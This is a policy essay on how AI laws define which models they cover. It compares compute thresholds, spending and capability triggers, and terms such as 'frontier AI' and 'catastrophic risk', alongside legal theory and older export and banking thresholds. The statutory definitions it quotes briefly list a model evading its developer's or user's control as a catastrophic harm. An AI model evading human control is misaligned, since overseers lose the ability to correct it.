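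| Laboratory with a model of 5 × 10^25, no revenue and $1.5 billion in AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retailer with a model of 10^24 and $20 billion in revenue, little of it from AI | No | No | No |

Sacks is therefore right that the draft bill would reach start-ups. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for now, because most start-ups build on other companies' models and few spend $14 million on a single training run. But he said "eventually", and if chips' performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the same run will cost about $1.9 million in five years.

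Fine-tuning could bring start-ups under the bill sooner, because the draft's compute total includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, might therefore count as having trained a frontier model. A similar question arises under SB 53, but fewer open-weight models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

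The burden on such a company would depend on the lower tier's duties. If Anthropic's bill divided duties as SB 53 does, a small company would face some paperwork but not the heavier duties. Raising the threshold could spare it even that, but at 10^27, the level Sacks associates with leading models, the bill would not cover most of Anthropic's own models of 2026.

The framework and the bill also seem to differ on later changes. Anthropic proposed that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with safeguards against too much discretion. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft bill "remarkably rigid". The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could strengthen the rules because the bill would override many state laws. *Anthropic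 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on state laws, but that would not affect the 10^25 threshold.

### Thresholds that change without a decision

Legislators could avoid relying on later decisions by writing the changes into the law. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a threshold might fall according to a formula. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 would be

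*T* = 10^26 / *r*^*t*

after *t* years. This keeps roughly the same level of ability covered, provided that legislators choose the right *r*, for which existing estimates range from 1.8 to 5.3.

Developers would keep most of their advance notice, because they could calculate the threshold for any future date. But the law would have to specify whether the threshold that applies is the one on the date training starts, the date it ends or the date the model is released. With *r* = 3, the threshold falls by a factor of 1.7 in six months, so a model planned at 60% of the threshold would be slightly above it by the end of a six-month training run. Models already on sale would also become covered as the threshold fell, unless the law exempted them.

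A falling threshold would quickly bring in smaller organisations, because computing gets cheaper at the same time. With *r* = 3 and chips improving by 49% a year, the cost of a training run at the threshold falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. A cost of $100 million would fall to about $1.1 million after three years, which a university laboratory might afford. Including smaller organisations makes sense if the ability in question is dangerous, but not if experience has shown it to be harmless.

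A relative threshold would instead move with the largest models, for instance by covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. This fits the AI Act, which compares models with the most advanced ones, and would keep regulators' workload steadier. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would add 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while fixed thresholds would add more each year.

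The table compares the two designs, using Epoch AI's estimates for the largest known training runs.

| October of | Threshold falling threefold a year from 10^26 | Threshold at a tenth of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^24 (from GPT-4) |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 (from Grok 4) |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25, or 10^26 if leading models use 10^27 |

Under the falling threshold, a model trained with 10^25 operations would have been exempt in 2023 and covered in 2026, and the reverse would have been true under the relative threshold. To choose between the formulas, legislators have to decide whether they are worried about a certain level of ability or about whichever models are the most advanced, and they can't decide that on technical grounds alone.

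The relative threshold is also more complicated and gives developers less advance notice. Companies rarely publish the compute behind their largest models, and in the last row, uncertainty about that figure changes the threshold by a factor of two. A developer could begin training above the threshold and finish below it because a rival had released a larger model. Regulators could prevent this by fixing each year's threshold in January, but they would still need reliable figures from the leading companies. The abandoned American export rule of 2025 was partly relative, because it exempted closed models smaller than the most advanced published one.

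### Company spending and capability scores

Another approach is to regulate companies by their size or spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that characteristics of the developer should trigger the rules, and suggests total annual spending on AI research or compute as one possible trigger. It would keep some rules based on models and their uses but give them less weight.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, using spending to decide which developers above its compute threshold have heavier duties. The test adds up AI-related development spending by a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The bill counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company treats it for accounting or tax purposes (U.S. House of Representatives, bill text).

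Counting spending makes several compute loopholes less useful. A teacher model, a failed experiment and a large batch of synthetic data all cost money, so they count even if the finished model took little compute to train. The long period also makes it harder for a company to stay below a tier by delaying a few purchases. One drawback is that spending on security and evaluation also counts, so a company just below a tier could enter it by testing its models more thoroughly.

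A company can add up its past spending before it begins training, so a spending threshold still gives advance notice. But the total can be hard to calculate, because a business that uses AI in many products has to decide how much of an engineer's salary or a data centre's cost belongs to AI development. A small company with an unusually efficient method could also stay below the limit while building a model as dangerous as a large company's.

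Financial thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic raised its suggested revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million in less than a year, which may reflect its own growth and that of its rivals more than any change in risk. Each dollar buys more computing and better methods every year, so companies below a fixed spending limit can build increasingly capable models.

A capability score is a more direct measure of what worries regulators. Legislators could cover any model that exceeds a set score on a test of, say, finding software flaws. They would not need to adjust that score as chips get cheaper or training methods improve, because a model that finds the flaws is covered however its developer trained it. Anthropic suggests that this kind of threshold may make sense if dangerous models start to need less compute.

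The developer would no longer know before training whether its model would meet the threshold, and might not be certain afterwards either. Suppose the test has 200 independent questions and the threshold is 60%. A model that would answer 60% of all such questions correctly will usually score between about 53% and 67%, depending on which questions are chosen. A developer could repeat the test until it got a favourable result, or use prompts that brought out less of the model's ability. Regulators would have to control how developers ran the test, and replace the test if its questions leaked into training data.

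JOLT Digest argues that regulation limited to certain models needs clear criteria, because a standard with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. A benchmark score is clearer than a general description of dangerous abilities, but someone still has to choose the benchmark, the testing conditions and the cutoff score. Those choices require more technical judgement than changing a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26.

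A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would combine most of these approaches. Its tests of a company's scale include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, and more than 500 AI employees. Another test is training with more than 10^26 operations, "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a company would also have to develop or control AI systems above a capability threshold, which the new commission would define. The commission would have to keep both the compute figure and the capability threshold up to date.

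## How definitions in words have travelled

A definition such as "the most advanced models" doesn't need amending when chips get cheaper or training methods improve, because the models it covers change with the field. Governments and companies have written several definitions in words since 2023. Some compare a model with the best existing ones, while others describe dangerous abilities or the harm that could follow. Drafters have copied these definitions as well as the compute thresholds, but have often kept a term and changed its meaning.

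### "Frontier AI" in 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments were aimed explicitly at frontier models. Digital Watch's text of the commitments, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, states that where they mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of models already at that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2.

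The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) pointed out that the commitments therefore did not apply to GPT-4 or to any model that was no better. That same month, Anderljung and colleagues had defined frontier models by their possible danger to public safety. A general-purpose model slightly weaker than GPT-4 but unusually good at designing toxins could have met their definition but would have fallen outside the White House's.

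The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, also initially defined frontier models by comparison. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement defines them as models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed such models. Taken literally, this could admit at most one company at a time, because only one deployed model can be better than all the others.

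The Frontier Model Forum has since changed the definition. *Our mission* requires a frontier model to outperform all other models "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The Forum says it made the definition broader than the state of the art so that more organisations could contribute. If a rival releases a better model in March 2026 and it is widely deployed from the start, the older model still counts as a frontier model until March 2027.

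### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government's definition of frontier AI, quoted by Out-Law News, covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". Because of the word "match", it included GPT-4, which the White House commitments had left out.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a longer version in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". This adds a test of danger to the comparison with the most advanced models, but it is unclear from the wording whether a narrow system must also match those models. If it must, few would qualify, since a program that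 designs proteins, for example, has little in common with GPT-4.

The summit chair's statement, also published by the UK government, described the result as only an "initial mutual understanding of frontier AI". The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, complained that the signatories had not agreed on criteria for identifying the most dangerous systems. It proposed treating models trained with 10^25 operations or more as high-risk.

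The next summit was in Seoul. The UK government published the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 and had added more organisations to the list by February 2025. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) follows the British wording closely, but it leaves out narrow AI and covers "models or systems", where a system can include the software and tools around a model. Including systems has since become more useful. Sexton warns that rules for models will not cover products such as OpenAI Codex, which let a model operate a computer and pose risks of their own.

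The companies also dropped the word "today's". In the Bletchley text, "today's" could refer to November 2023, in which case any model as good as GPT-4 would always count as frontier AI, or to whatever day someone reads the definition. The Seoul wording fits the second reading better. On that reading, GPT-4 stopped being frontier AI once better models appeared.

| Text | Comparison | What it covers |
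|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | Generative models |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | Large models for a wide variety of tasks |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | General-purpose models and some narrow AI |
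| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | General-purpose models or systems |
| Frontier Model Forum, current | Better than all others widely deployed for 12 months | General-purpose models |

CSIS notes that the British government has since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that the later summits in Paris and India dropped "safety" from their titles. The Seoul definition is still in use, but only in a voluntary text, so no regulator has had to apply it to a disputed case.

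### How later texts used the term

The EU's AI Act uses a similar definition to the British one, but without the term "frontier AI". Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Council's draft of 28 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit, already made that comparison. The EU and several member states had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so the drafters may well have borrowed the phrase, though no document discussed here confirms it.

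American states did the opposite, keeping the name "frontier model" but dropping the comparison to other models. California, New York and Illinois define the term by 10^26 operations. The two kinds of definition can cover entirely different models. According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Sexton's list of seven frontier models from the same month includes none of them, although it includes a later version of Grok 4. Developers rarely publish their compute totals, so some of the seven may also have exceeded 10^26. Even so, a list of the largest known training runs was a poor guide to which models were then the most advanced.

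President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026) defines the term differently. A "covered frontier model" is one that does well enough on classified tests of cyber ability, so a model that led the world in biology but was ordinary at hacking would not qualify. According to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, the order was a response to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos that could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help.

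The term "frontier" has spread widely and remained in use after a change of president, but it gives little indication of which models a text covers. The Trump order uses it in a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out using that section to create a compulsory licence.

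### Applying "match or exceed" before training

Suppose a company is about to start an eight-month training run and wants to know whether the finished model will match the most advanced ones. It uses a benchmark index on which the best model now scores 60. The leading score rises by 14 points a year, the recent rate in Epoch AI's index. From smaller trial runs, the company estimates that its new model will score 66, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

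The company still has to choose which models to compare it with, and the choice largely determines the answer.

| Comparison | Score to reach | Chance that the new model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Best model when training starts | 60 | 88% |
| Best model when training ends | 69 | 25% |
| Best model that has been widely deployed for 12 months when training ends | 55 | 98% |

The Seoul definition does not specify a date, so the company could defend either of the first two answers. The last row follows the Frontier Model Forum's current rule, which is the easiest of the three to apply because the company can already see most of the models it will be compared with. All three percentages assume that rivals improve exactly on trend. In practice the company would be less certain about the second row, since it cannot see what its rivals are training.

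A single index also hides differences between abilities. A model might be the best at biology but lag at programming, and it is unclear whether "match or exceed the capabilities" requires more than one ability.

If the company plans to use 4 × 10^25 operations, it can settle the legal question much sooner from its compute estimate. Even if the estimate is off by 30%, the total will be between 2.8 × 10^25 and 5.2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold and below California's. Under the Trump order, the company could not work out the answer itself because the tests are classified, but the order plans for a procedure for developers to ask the government about a model still in development.

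A regulator could make the comparison workable by publishing a list of reference models and a test each January. The company would then know what score it had to match, though it would still have to predict its own. But this would turn the definition into a number that the regulator has to update every year.

### What each ingredient of a definition does

The Institute for Law and AI analysed such choices in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, written after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The institute argues that the terms "frontier model", "dual-use foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", though not synonyms, all respond to the same problem, which is that the most advanced models raise difficulties that less advanced ones do not. It breaks the possible definitions down into five elements.

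| Ingredient | What it makes easier | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs, such as compute, parameters and data | Knowing early whether the rule applies | Keeping up with better training methods |
| Capabilities | Covering strong models however developers trained them | Measuring reliably, and regulating before training ends |
| Risk | Leaving out capable models that have proved harmless | Measuring, which is even more difficult than for capabilities |
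| How well people understand the model | Covering unfamiliar models and releasing familiar ones | Deciding when a model is well enough understood |
| Context of use | Allowing for the number and kind of users | Defining the category without help from other ingredients |

The institute considers compute easy to measure, monitor and verify, but this is true only for someone with the developer's records. Like Heim and Koessler, it regards compute as only an indirect sign of risk, and it warns that definitions built on several layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Companies may also start designing their models around the measure, which would make it less informative.

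The fourth ingredient, which the institute calls "epistemic", separates well-understood models from those that may hold surprises. It depends on what regulators and researchers know, as well as the developer. The institute's precedent is the US Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals already made in the country. Anything not on the list is "new", and a manufacturer needs permission to make it. An AI law could similarly stop treating a model as frontier once regulators understood it.

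The European Commission reasoned this way in 2023, when it justified the 10^25 threshold partly by saying that people did not yet understand the models above it well enough. The threshold cannot reflect what people have learned since. A new model no more capable than GPT-4 would still be above it if it were trained with as much compute, even though people have had more than three years to study models of that ability.

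Definitions in words also leave more for courts to decide. In 2010 the US Department of Energy interpreted "small electric motor" in a federal statute to mean a motor of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. A court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that required courts to accept such readings. A judge today would choose whichever interpretation seemed closer to the statute, unless Congress had authorised the department to define the term.

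If Congress regulated "the most advanced models" and said nothing more, a company could use the same argument against any list or threshold that an agency adopted. The institute's paper recommends that Congress expressly authorise an agency to define the term and update the definition. The authorisation also has to be broad enough to cover measures other than compute, because an agency that could only reset a compute figure might be unable to switch to another measure if compute stopped being useful.

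### "Dual-use foundation model"

"Dual-use" normally describes goods with both civilian and military uses. President Biden's order applied the term to AI models, but its definition lost legal force when the order was repealed. The Commerce Department had not yet completed its rule repeating the definition.

Later laws use other terms: California, New York and Illinois regulate "frontier models", and Trump's order regulates "covered frontier models". The repeal of Biden's order was probably not the main reason for the change, at least in California. SB 1047 already used "covered model" in 2024, when Biden's order was still in force, even though the bill took its number and unit from that order.

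Parts of the order's definition outlasted the term it defined. SB 53 repeats, with slight changes, the order's three examples of dangerous abilities, which concerned weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control. It refers to "expert-level assistance" with weapons for anyone, not only non-experts, and to a model evading control by any means, not only deception. But the state laws list these harms separately from the definition of a frontier model, so a model can be a frontier model in California without having any dangerous ability.

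### "Systemic risk"

In finance, systemic risk usually means the danger that one bank's failure will spread to others. The AI Act adapts the term to general-purpose models. Under Article 3, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies and people who use it. The effect on the market may come from the model's wide reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

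Within the EU, the Commission's guidelines and code of practice still use the term because they exist to apply the Act. The code interprets the term broadly. According to CSIS, it includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code's examples of serious incidents include the death of one person, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to the environment.

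The American state laws use the term "catastrophic risk", which covers much less than the EU's "systemic risk". If a model helped someone manipulate millions of voters without injuring anyone or damaging property, the EU could treat this as a systemic risk, but it would not be a catastrophic risk in California. Companies that sell a model in both places therefore have to look for more kinds of harm under EU law.

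Proposals have sometimes used the EU's number without its term. The Centre for Future Generations proposed classing models above 10^25 operations as "high-risk", a phrase the AI Act already uses for systems in sensitive areas such as employment. A reader who knew only the Act could easily mistake the proposal for a rule about how people use AI.

### "Catastrophic risk"

California's definition uses both words and numbers, but its numbers measure harm. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

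- death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The text in AGORA excludes information that is already public in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

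Legislators changed these numbers too. SB 1047 had used $500 million, and earlier versions of SB 53 had required 100 deaths or injuries. The enacted version lowered this to 50, and New York, Illinois and the Massachusetts bill have since adopted the lower figure, according to CSIS.

New York copied the whole definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the article that legislators passed in 2025 and replaces it with a new one. The only visible change to the definition is that New York spells out the numbers in "fifty people" and "one billion dollars".

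The copying was deliberate. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and that legislators then won back a few stronger provisions. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes the governor's complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The original bill already contained the 10^26 threshold, so a precise compute threshold had not been enough to satisfy her.

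Illinois legislators had more than one set of definitions to choose from. An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly uses the term "critical risk", which it defines as "foreseeable and non-trivial". Another bill copies California's legislative findings as well as its definitions. The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber passed uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the final act closely follows the California and New York definitions. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

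The Illinois bill departs from California by giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as New York does, instead of 15 days. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also gives the Illinois limit as 72 hours, but CSIS gives it as 15 days.

Summaries can distort this kind of definition as easily as they distort a compute threshold. CSIS describes the state laws as requiring more than 50 to 100 deaths "and" more than $1 billion in damage, but the statutes use "or". With "and", an attack that killed 1,000 people but did little property damage would not count.

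The definition of catastrophic risk does not become obsolete as training methods improve, because the death of more than 50 people is equally serious however much compute the model needed. But its numerical thresholds can still leave gaps. If a model carried out four separate cyberattacks that each caused $300 million in damage, none would meet the $1 billion test unless a court treated them as a single incident, even though the total damage would be $1.2 billion.

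The larger gap comes from the compute threshold, which is part of the definition of catastrophic risk because only a "frontier model" can pose one under SB 53. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, the law would not count this as a catastrophic risk, however many people might die. The legislature's own findings use "catastrophic risk" more loosely and apply it to models behind the frontier as well. New York and Illinois copied the definition, including the threshold, so their laws have the same gap.

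## What legal theory and older numerical thresholds show

SB 53 uses a number to decide which models it covers, but describes the harms their developers must look for mostly in words. Legal scholars distinguish between a *rule*, whose content lawmakers fix in advance, and a *standard*, whose content a court or official settles when applying it. A requirement that landlords keep flats at 18 °C or above is a rule. A requirement that they keep flats fit to live in is a standard, and a tenant may not know what it requires until a judge has looked at the flat. A law that covers models above a compute threshold is using a rule, while one that covers "the most advanced models" is using a standard.

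### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice largely as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers have to work out its content beforehand. A standard usually costs more to use, because people have to predict how a court will interpret it, and the court then has to do the interpreting. If writing the rule costs an extra *F*, and applying the standard costs an extra *a* on each occasion, the rule becomes cheaper after

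*F* / *a*

occasions. Suppose that finding a good threshold takes $5 million of research, and that a standard costs developers and regulators an extra $200,000 each time they ask whether a model is covered. The rule pays for itself after 25 models. Ten developers that each train three large models a year would reach that number in ten months. If the rule went out of date every six months, however, they would apply it only 15 times before someone had to rewrite it, and the standard would be cheaper. The dollar figures are invented, but the pattern is general: few regulated firms and fast change both favour a standard.

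Compute thresholds fit this pattern less well than they seem to, because far more companies have to check whether a definition covers them than are actually covered. Thousands of AI companies need to know that SB 53 does not apply to them. Nearly all of them can tell immediately from the 10^26 threshold, but some would have to pay a lawyer to find out if the law used a standard instead.

The thresholds also took unusually little work to write. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 as an illustration, and legislators copied it from the American order with almost no effort. On Kaplow's account, the work of making a rule lies in finding out what it should contain. Copying a rule saves the work of drafting it, but can't supply research that nobody did.

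Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires. This matters more when the harm is severe. If a court decided in 2030 what "the most advanced models" had meant in 2026, it could fine a developer that had guessed wrong, but it could not undo an attack.

Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A threshold of 10^25 fits badly mainly because it uses only one variable. A rule that combined compute, spending and test scores might fit better, and a judge who looked only at compute would do no better than the threshold. Critics nevertheless often treat poor fit as a defect of rules in general. JOLT Digest, for instance, predicts that operation counts will always cover some low-risk models and miss some high-risk ones. The EU's AI Act keeps its rule simple and corrects it with standards. A developer can argue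 that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can give a model below it the same classification as those above.

Kaplow's comparison assumes that compliance costs are public knowledge, but AI developers know much more than regulators about their own costs and models. A standard lets them exploit this, for example by exaggerating what a safeguard would cost. The problem is worse when a field has few firms and each can afford to contest every decision. Developers can also design around a rule, as the loopholes in compute counting show, but they cannot get an exemption from a 10^26 threshold by claiming hardship.

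The argument leads to a different conclusion for the duties that apply once a model is covered. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators begin mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and move towards specific rules as they learn more. They also recommend that regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but lack the right incentives. They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. They acknowledge that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

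Their advice is compatible with a numerical threshold, because a law can use a rule to select companies and a standard to set their duties. The American state laws come close to this. They fix 10^26 in advance but leave each large developer to write its own safety framework. Courts could also use compute without any threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that the amount of training compute could help a court decide, in an ordinary negligence case, whether a developer should have foreseen a harm.

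### What counting does to a problem

Kaplow assumes that lawmakers know which problem they want to solve. Deborah Stone, a political scientist, argues that counting helps define the problem. To count things, people must first decide which ones belong together, and that means ignoring differences between them. One of her examples is a United Nations measure of violence against women. At a committee meeting in 2009, Bangladeshi members wanted psychological violence to include throwing a woman out of the house, blaming her for giving birth to a girl, and taking further wives. The final list omitted most of their suggestions. Where such treatment is common, a survey based on that list will therefore find less violence than one that included their suggestions.

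A compute threshold reflects a similar choice. It treats a general chatbot and a scientific model as alike if they took the same number of operations to train, and it identifies the problem as wealthy developers training large models. Colorado's 2024 AI law instead covered systems that make, or play a substantial part in, important decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing, health care and a few other matters. A program for sorting job applications, trained with 10^20 operations, could be "high-risk" under Colorado's law but fall outside SB 53.

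Stone advises asking who designed a measure and what they left out. The 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 had no authors from organisations of workers, tenants or borrowers. Their absence may help explain why the figure suits worries about weapons and loss of control better than worries about unfair decisions, although the paper was openly about threats to public safety.

Stone goes further and calls numbers fictions, no truer than poems. That claim is too broad, because if every number were equally invented, nobody could say that one threshold is worse than another. Once people have agreed which operations to count, an estimate of a model's training compute is either about right or wrong. Loss also falls as compute grows, regardless of who chose to measure it. Stone's point applies fully to the decision to regulate by compute and to where the threshold is set, but much less to the measurement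 itself.

### Why officials who expect a challenge prefer numbers

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) that when officials rely strictly on numbers instead of their own judgement, it is more often a sign of weakness than of power. Officials with strong rivals can't simply decide, as trusted officials can, so they need a method that appears to leave no room for favouritism.

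The main example is cost-benefit analysis, which Porter traces to the US Army Corps of Engineers rather than to economists. A 1936 law allowed the Corps to build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits would exceed the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, then sent representatives to Congress to attack the Corps's figures. The Corps had to explain its sampling, its freight forecasts and the interest rate it assumed. A long fight with another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over a dam on the Kings River in California increased the pressure for uniform methods. Porter calls the resulting influence of economists "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", meaning that others let them take part in important decisions because they seem only to follow rules.

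Several features of AI law fit this account. California's legislators kept the number in the statute and removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to redefine large developers. The United Kingdom has no compute threshold. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes British regulation as traditionally closed and informal, and the American style as open, quantitative and adversarial. President Trump's 2026 order publishes no threshold and relies on classified tests, which outsiders cannot easily dispute.

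Kaplow's theory explains much of the same evidence without relying on distrust, since companies benefit from a rule they can apply cheaply. Porter's own history also includes a case in which public challenge didn't produce numbers. After scandals among insurers in Victorian England, the government tried to impose standard accounts, but accountants and actuaries persuaded it to rely on their professional judgement. Porter can reply that the Victorian professions were strong enough to resist and that American accountants in the 1930s were not. But his theory then needs a way to measure a group's strength in advance. Otherwise, any group that adopts a number will count as weak simply because it did so.

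Numbers don't necessarily end the argument either. In the Kings River dispute, a presidential directive made the choice of which agency would build the dam depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits. The agencies calculated those benefits differently and got different answers, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Porter finds the same escalation in taxation, where accountants look for loopholes and the authorities write longer rules to close them. Rules for counting training compute have begun to follow this course. President Biden's order stated its threshold in a sentence, and less than two years later the European Commission needed detailed guidelines on what to count.

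### Export limits on computers

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American limit on exporting powerful computers. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on strategic goods through a committee called CoCom. In 1991 they began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure that anyone could calculate from a machine's design. The United States and Japan set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS, and the American government raised it to 1,500 within three years. CoCom closed in 1994, but the Wassenaar Arrangement, a larger group of countries that took over much of its work in 1996, also used MTOPS in its control lists.

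In 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups. The table gives the performance above which exporters needed a licence to sell to the group that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
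| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. The officials who set the 1995 figures drew on a study by Stanford researchers, which was a better basis than "one power of ten above the largest machine". The researchers reasoned that a useful limit must lie above the performance of computers too common to control and below the performance that important military work requires. If ordinary computers become fast enough for that work, no such limit exists.

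Congress made the limits harder to change. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and the president had to wait 180 days after telling Congress before raising that figure. In 1999 Apple was selling a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS threshold. Apple advertised the restriction in a television commercial that showed tanks surrounding the machine. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

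The rating applied to single machines, so the limit did not cover clusters that buyers built from many permitted computers. Officials changed the limit often but kept the unit, MTOPS, for 15 years. In 2006 the United States replaced it with a formula that weights processors by type. The new limit started at 0.75 weighted trillion operations per second and had reached 29 by 2018.

Manufacturers have designed products to stay under such limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered a version of its A100 with slower connections. A year later the government rewrote the criteria to cover that version.

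The export limits applied to a computer's rated speed, which a buyer, seller or customs officer could check from its specifications. Training compute is a total that often only the developer knows. Cheaper hardware gave officials a reason to raise the export limits, because refusing to sell a computer achieves nothing once the buyer can get an equally fast one elsewhere. That reasoning doesn't apply well to reporting rules, since a report on a dangerous model remains useful even if 50 other developers have to file one. Better training methods are also a reason to lower a compute threshold over time.

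The Stanford reasoning does apply to compute thresholds. If small companies can train a dangerous model for the price of an ordinary one, no threshold will cover the dangerous models without also covering the ordinary ones.

### The $50 billion line for banks

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, required stricter supervision of bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to meet tougher capital and liquidity requirements, undergo regular stress tests and plan how they would be wound up if they failed. In 2009 the Treasury had proposed letting the Federal Reserve identify the most important firms by their size, debts and links to other firms. Congress instead wrote a number into the law. Porter would expect this, because the crisis had badly damaged confidence in the Federal Reserve's judgement. Congress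 did not explain in the act why it chose $50 billion.

In 2012 the council of regulators created by Dodd-Frank also used the $50 billion figure to help choose which insurers and other non-banks to examine for risks to the financial system. It started with companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other criteria, such as having more than 15 dollars of assets for every dollar of equity. Heim and Koessler want a first filter of this kind for AI, though the council's version already included a second measure. The council dropped this filter in 2019.

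Assets alone show little about how a bank raises its money, how closely it is tied to other banks or how risky its loans are. A regional bank that took deposits and lent to local businesses reached the threshold at the same size as a much more complicated firm. The threshold also stayed at $50 billion as the economy grew. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor responsible for supervision, suggested in 2014 that $100 billion would be better. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, also came to agree that $50 billion was too low.

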